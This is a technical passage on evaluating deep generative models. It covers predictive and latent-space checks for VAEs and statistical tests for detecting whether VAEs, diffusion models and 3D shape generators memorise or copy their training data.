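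They compute the statistic for held-out data, for data generated from the prior, and for reconstructions, which they get by encoding a real observation and decoding the result. To answer the first question, they compare the generated data with the held-out data. For the second, they update the simple model with the original observation before scoring its reconstruction, which shows, for example, whether a reconstructed 8 is still an 8. For the third, they check whether the reconstructions as a group resemble the data and whether the pooled encodings resemble the prior. They estimate the size of each difference instead of testing whether it is zero, because nearly every model would fail that test.

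They trained 66 VAEs on the digits and 23 on the sentences. Ranking the models by likelihood did not generally give the same order as ranking them by these differences. On the digits, the models that best reproduced the statistics had log-likelihoods of around −90 nats per image, while the best log-likelihood was −78.9. This may be partly because the simple model treats the pixels as independent once the digit is known, so its score leaves out much of the fine detail that raises the likelihood.

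The likelihood also gave little indication of how much the models used z. Two VAEs with the same type of decoder had log-likelihoods of −79.3 and −78.9, but the first encoded no information in z, while the second had a rate of 9.8 nats. The 0.4-nat difference in log-likelihood is well within the error of these estimates. For another model, the estimated ELBO was 1.2 nats above the estimated log-likelihood, although the true ELBO cannot exceed the true log-likelihood.

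On the sentences, the results depended on the statistic. Models that ignored z produced sentences of realistic lengths, but only models with a high rate encoded the length of a particular sentence in z, and they did so only partially. A higher rate made the results on topics worse in every comparison. So no single amount of information in z was best, and a user who cared about topics would have chosen a different model from one who cared about length.

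Some of the VAEs had an extra training penalty, based on maximum mean discrepancy, that pushed the pooled encodings towards the prior. The penalty worked when its weight was large enough, but the generated data did not consistently improve. Passing the latent-space check therefore did not guarantee good samples, even when the model used z.

### Separating the encoder's errors from the model's

For a VAE, all the latent-space checks use the encoder in place of the true posterior, so errors in the encoder can make a correct model fail them. In the model x = 2z + noise, the true posterior variance is 0.2. If an encoder gave the right mean but a variance of only 0.1, the pooled draws would have variance 0.9 instead of 1, even for data that came from the model. With 1,000 observations, this is more than two standard errors too low. VAE training tends to produce encoders that are too narrow because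 it penalises this error only lightly. *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* (2025) warns of a similar problem with holdout checks, where the quality of the approximate posterior limits how well calibrated the p-values are.

Simulated data can show how much of a mismatch comes from the encoder. We draw z from the prior, generate x with the decoder, encode x, and pool the encodings. Because the data come from the model, any difference between the pooled encodings and the prior comes from the encoder. Cook, Gelman and Rubin used the same idea in 2006 to find errors in software that samples from posteriors. If the pooled encodings match the prior for simulated data but not for held-out data, the decoder or the prior needs changing.

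## Testing whether the model has copied its training data

A model can predict new data well and pass predictive checks on held-out data even though it has memorised some of its training examples. Memorising an example means giving it an unusually high probability, or reproducing it, only because it was in the training set. This is a serious fault if the examples are private or copyrighted. A model of medical scans might generate a near-duplicate of one patient's scan.

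Held-out likelihood can miss copying because it is an average over examples the model has never seen. Comparing it with the training likelihood helps, but the gap between the two averages reveals little about any single training example.

### Leaving one example out

To measure memorisation one example at a time, van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, compare the example's log-probability with and without it in the training set:

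M(i) = log p(xᵢ; fitted to all the data) − log p(xᵢ; fitted without xᵢ)

A score of 10 means that including the example makes it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable.

The average of M(i) over the training set is the training log-likelihood per observation minus its leave-one-out cross-validated value, so it estimates the optimism of the training score. This average can be small even when a few observations have very large scores. If 60 of 60,000 images had a score of 80 nats and the rest had zero, the average would be 0.08 nats. In the MNIST experiments of Burda and colleagues, the training score exceeded the test score by far more than that, 0.6 to 0.8 nats.

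Some models depend on single examples much more than others. When a normal distribution with known variance is fitted to 1,000 observations, even an observation three standard deviations from the mean has a score of only 0.009 nats, because the other 999 determine the mean almost completely. In a kernel density estimate centred on the observations, an observation whose only near neighbour is five kernel widths away has a score of about 12.5 nats, because nearly all the density there comes from the observation itself. Van den Burg and Williams suspected that deep generative models behave like kernel density estimates where data are sparse.

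Computing the scores exactly would require refitting the model once for every example. Instead, they ran ten-fold cross-validation on ten different random divisions of the data. Each example was in the training data for 90 of the resulting 100 models. Its estimated score is the log of its average probability under those 90 models minus the log of its average probability under the other ten.

### Memorised images in variational autoencoders

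They applied this to VAEs on three sets of images. All scores are in nats.

| Training images | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, learning rate 0.001 | −18 | 4.4 | 210 |
| MNIST digits, learning rate 0.0001 | −13 | 3.5 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | −180 | 97 | 900 |
| CelebA faces | −450 | 60 | 6,500 |

Scores can be compared only within a data set, as in the two MNIST rows. With the higher learning rate, the training loss was clearly lower than the test loss. With the lower rate this gap disappeared, yet some scores remained high. The image with the highest score had a log-probability of about −178 when the model had not been trained on it and −97 when it had. The second figure is about average for images of the same digit, so training on the image raised its probability from that of an extreme outlier to that of a typical example.

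Van den Burg and Williams classed the 5% of the 162,770 CelebA faces with the highest memorisation scores as highly memorised. More than half of these had log-probabilities within the central 90% of the whole training set. If memorisation were unrelated to probability, about 90% would have fallen in that range, so improbable images were still more likely to be highly memorised. But discarding the images to which the model assigns low probability would leave thousands of highly memorised ones. Some highly memorised images also did not look odd to a person.

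Stopping training early would not have solved the problem either, because with the higher learning rate, the top MNIST scores were already large before the gap between training and test loss appeared.

Part of each score may come from the VAE's encoder rather than its decoder. Van den Burg and Williams estimated each log-probability by importance sampling from the encoder, with 256 draws for MNIST and 128 for the other sets. When they left an image out of training, the encoder had not seen it either, so the estimate may have been too low for that reason alone. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, a similar error reached 165 nats per image. Annealed importance sampling, which does not need the encoder, would show how much of each score comes from the decoder.

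A smaller bias comes from averaging probabilities over 90 models on one side of the comparison and ten on the other. The few models that give an image the highest probability dominate each average, and the highest probability among 90 models will usually exceed the highest among ten. If an image's log-probability varied normally between models with a standard deviation of 5 nats, this would add 2 to 3 nats to its score. Bias may therefore account for most of the median scores on MNIST, but it could not account for most of a score of 80.

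### The inference from NVAE's held-out likelihood

A year earlier, Vahdat and Kautz (2020) had relied on held-out likelihood to rule out memorisation in NVAE, a VAE with dozens of groups of latent variables and the first to generate convincing faces at 256 × 256 pixels. They wrote that because a VAE's likelihood can be estimated on held-out images, "we can ensure that the model is not memorizing the training set". They added that they had never seen overfitting as they made the model larger.

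Their argument rules out wholesale copying, which would show up in the held-out likelihood, but not the copying of a few images. One of their data sets had 63,000 training faces, and NVAE scored 0.69 bits per colour value on its held-out images. Suppose we modified the model so that 1% of its samples were exact copies of 63 of the training faces. Its held-out log-likelihood would fall by at most 0.01 nats per image. Its average training score would improve by about 0.0007 bits per colour value, since only one training face in a thousand would be copied. Neither change would be visible in scores rounded to two decimals.

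None of this is evidence that NVAE memorised anything. As further evidence against copying, Vahdat and Kautz displayed generated faces beside the most similar training faces, and the generated faces were clearly different people. Many papers include such a figure, but it covers only a handful of samples and depends on the measure of similarity.

### Shifted images and the ratio test

The usual measure is Euclidean distance between pixels, which Theis and colleagues showed can fail when an image is shifted slightly. They cropped each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to its top-left 28 × 28 pixels. Then they moved the cropping window down and to the right by one to four pixels and searched for the original crop nearest to each shifted image. The shifted images looked almost the same, but in their examples a two-pixel shift was enough to make a different image the nearest. A model that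 stored slightly shifted copies would therefore pass the check. Vahdat and Kautz reduced this risk by shrinking their images fourfold before comparing them, which turns a two-pixel shift into half a pixel.

A distance also needs a cutoff to separate copies from images that are merely similar. A common solution is to divide the distance from a generated sample to its nearest training example by the distance to its second nearest. For example, if the distances are 1 and 4, the ratio is 0.25, so the sample is much closer to one training example than to any other. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) counts a sample as a copy when the ratio is below one third. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) uses squared distances in its definition, so the equivalent cutoff would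 be one ninth.

The ratio test can raise false alarms in low dimensions. If training points are scattered evenly in D dimensions, a new observation has a ratio below r with probability rᴰ. With a cutoff of one third, this probability is 33% in one dimension, 11% in two and 0.002% in ten. Images have thousands of pixels, but they may vary in far fewer independent ways, so the right value of D is unclear. It is safer to compute the ratio for held-out observations too and count how many fall below the cutoff.

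Duplicates cause the opposite error. If the training set contains the same picture twice, an exact copy has two equally near neighbours and the test misses it. This is a realistic problem because models are most likely to reproduce duplicated images. Van den Burg and Williams happened to recognise several CIFAR-10 cars among the sample images in two well-known papers on diffusion models, and each car appeared in the training set more than once, with slight variations. Gegenfurtner and colleagues mention a version of the test that uses the average distance to several neighbours, which would be less sensitive to a single duplicate.

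### Ranking generated samples against held-out data

Instead of choosing a cutoff, one can use held-out data to find out how close to the training set a new observation normally lies. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned this idea into a rank test:

1. For each of n held-out observations, find the distance to the nearest training example.
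2. Do the same for each of m generated samples.
3. Compare every generated sample with every held-out observation, and let U be the number of pairs in which the generated sample is farther from the training set.
4. Standardise U to get Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

If the model matches the true distribution, the generated sample is farther away in half of the pairs on average, and Z is close to a standard normal variable when there are more than 20 generated samples and more than 20 held-out ones. A strongly negative Z is evidence of copying. In a small example with held-out distances of 3, 5 and 6 and generated distances of 1, 2 and 4, the generated sample is farther away in only one of the nine pairs, so U = 1 and Z = −1.5.

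Meehan and colleagues trained VAEs of different sizes on MNIST. The larger ones had clearly negative scores and the smaller ones had positive scores, but the gap between the training and held-out ELBO did not follow this pattern. The models with the best held-out ELBO had scores near zero.

A single score for the whole data set can be misleading, because a model may copy in one region and fit badly in another. Meehan and colleagues found that one of their VAEs had Z = −8.54 in a region of MNIST where it copied and +3.30 in a region where it fit badly. They therefore divided the data into clusters with k-means and ran the test in each. The scores need to be inspected separately, because averaging them can hide the copying again. Copying and poor fit can also cancel out within a cluster, as *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) demonstrated on two interlocking half-moons. Smaller clusters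 would help, but each needs its own held-out data. For one image generator, Meehan and colleagues had only 50 held-out images per class, enough for three clusters. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* proposed another test that is guaranteed to detect copying given enough data.

The rank test also tends to miss rare copies. Suppose 1% of generated samples are exact copies and the rest are perfect draws from the true distribution. The generated sample is farther away in 49.5% of pairs instead of 50%. With 2,500 samples of each kind, the expected Z is only −0.6, even though 25 of the generated samples are exact copies. The ratio test would find those 25, unless the examples they copy appear more than once in the training set.

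### Rank scores for 3D shapes

*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the rank test to models that generate three-dimensional objects. With 100 generated and 100 held-out chairs, scores ranged from −7.02 for an early model, which visibly reproduced training chairs, to +9.25 for a later one. A generated chair was farther from the training set than a held-out chair in 21% of pairs for the early model and 88% for the later one.

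A high score does not prove that a model is original, because misshapen chairs are also far from every training chair. Pu and colleagues therefore compared scores only between models with similar sample quality. In such a comparison, training on randomly rotated shapes reduced copying, raising the score from −3.12 to −1.66.

The choice of distance can reverse the result. For one 3D model, Z was +15.70 using features from a general image network, +2.49 using a network designed to detect copied images, and −5.60 using a distance that compares the objects' silhouettes from ten viewpoints. The silhouette distance deserves the most trust here because, when people checked 133 generated shapes, it was the best of seven distances at finding the training shape that had been copied. But −5.60 reflects a small average effect. With 2,500 shapes on each side, it means that the generated shape was farther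 away in 45% of pairs. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they generated shapes from training prompts, which may have made the scores lower than new prompts would have.

### Why a perfectly trained diffusion model copies

A diffusion model's network learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, which amounts to guessing the clean image. The loss is the average squared error, so the best guess is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

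With a finite training set, the only possible clean images are the training examples. Ignoring a rescaling of the image, the guess that minimises the loss for a noisy input y is

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / (2σ²))

and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 0 and 1, and y = 0.6. When σ = 1, the best guess is 0.525, a blend of the two. When σ = 0.1, it is 0.99995, practically a copy of the second example. Generation starts from pure noise and ends with almost none, so it finishes at a training example. Bonnaire and colleagues note that this is inevitable unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

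Minimising a diffusion model's training loss completely would make the model reproduce its training data, which is as useless as a mixture whose components have all collapsed onto single observations. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with supervised learning, where a network can fit its training labels perfectly and still predict new ones well. A diffusion model generates new images only because its training stops short of the minimum or because its network cannot represent the function that minimises the loss.

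### When copying begins

To find out how long training can continue safely, Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces from CelebA. Image quality, measured by FID, peaked after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of faces. Copying, measured by the ratio test, began after about 300 steps per training image. By that rule, copying starts at about 300,000 steps with 1,000 images and at about 3 million with 10,000. With fewer than about 330 images, it would start before image quality peaked.

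Copying began later with more images even when the researchers used the whole training set in every step, which trained the network on each image equally often whatever the size of the set. The delay is therefore not due only to less frequent training on each image. Their explanation is that the function that minimises the loss has a smooth part, close to the function for the true distribution, and a jagged part that depends on the particular training images. The network learns the smooth part first, and learning the jagged part takes longer as the number of images grows.

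Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that diffusion models generalise before they memorise, and recommended a stopping time that grows with the data set's size. Marion and Wu confirmed the linear relationship on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Larger networks started copying sooner but reached better image quality before copying began.

Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, varied the size of the training set on four collections of images and found that samples changed gradually from copies to new images as the set grew. Wider networks needed more data for this change. This is compatible with the finding by Bonnaire and colleagues that the smallest safe data set hardly depends on the network's size, because they stopped each network when its quality peaked, which happened sooner for wider networks. If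 all the networks train for equally long, the wider ones get further into the copying phase.

Pham also found samples that were far from every training image but very close to other generated samples. These were most common during the change from copying to generalising. A model that keeps generating the same few images that are not in the training set would pass both the ratio test and the rank test, so generated samples should be compared with one another as well as with the training set.

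### Does the train-test gap matter for diffusion models?

Marion and Wu argue that the usual gap between training and test performance gives little information about what a diffusion model generates. Their best evidence concerns distances between distributions, such as FID. As their models went from producing new images to producing near-copies, the distance from the generated images to the training set remained almost equal to the distance to the test set. For a true distance d, the triangle inequality explains why:

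|d(generated, training) − d(generated, test)| ≤ d(training, test)

The training and test sets are close to each other because they come from the same source. A model that generates perfect copies of the training set is therefore also close to the test set. A worsening FID doesn't mean that copying has begun, either. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, FID rose and fell again during training, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

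The argument is much weaker for the loss itself. Marion and Wu concede that the test loss can detect memorisation, and they define the onset of memorisation as the moment when the test loss separates from the training loss. In experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, the two losses, measured at a low noise level, separated some time before the first copies appeared. The gap between the losses is therefore a useful early warning of widespread copying. It doesn't measure image quality, so practitioners tend to watch FID instead.

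Averaging the gap over the whole data set can still hide copying that affects only part of it, as it did for the VAEs. In *Carré du champ flow matching*, Bamberger, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained a model closely related to diffusion models on a small and a large circle, with eight training points on each. By the time the model reproduced the small circle well, its samples on the large one, where the points were farther apart, had collapsed onto the training points, so no single stopping time suited both. They conclude that memorisation depends on how sparse the data are locally, so it can occur even in a large data set.

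Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two large commercial image generators, reproduced a non-negligible part of their training data. These studies are a reason to doubt Marion and Wu's claim that the absence of memorisation in large models is essentially explained. Marion and Wu reason that, with enough data, copying would begin only after more training than is practical. That is plausible for a typical image, but duplicated images and images from sparse regions of the data may be copied much earlier.

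### Limiting the score of every example

Differential privacy protects unusual examples as well as typical ones. A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Van den Burg and Williams point out that no leave-one-out memorisation score can then exceed ε. With ε = 1, the highest possible score is 1 nat, compared with 80 and 210 for their two MNIST models. However, a highest observed score of 1 would not prove that the algorithm is private, because the definition covers every possible data set and the scores come from only one.
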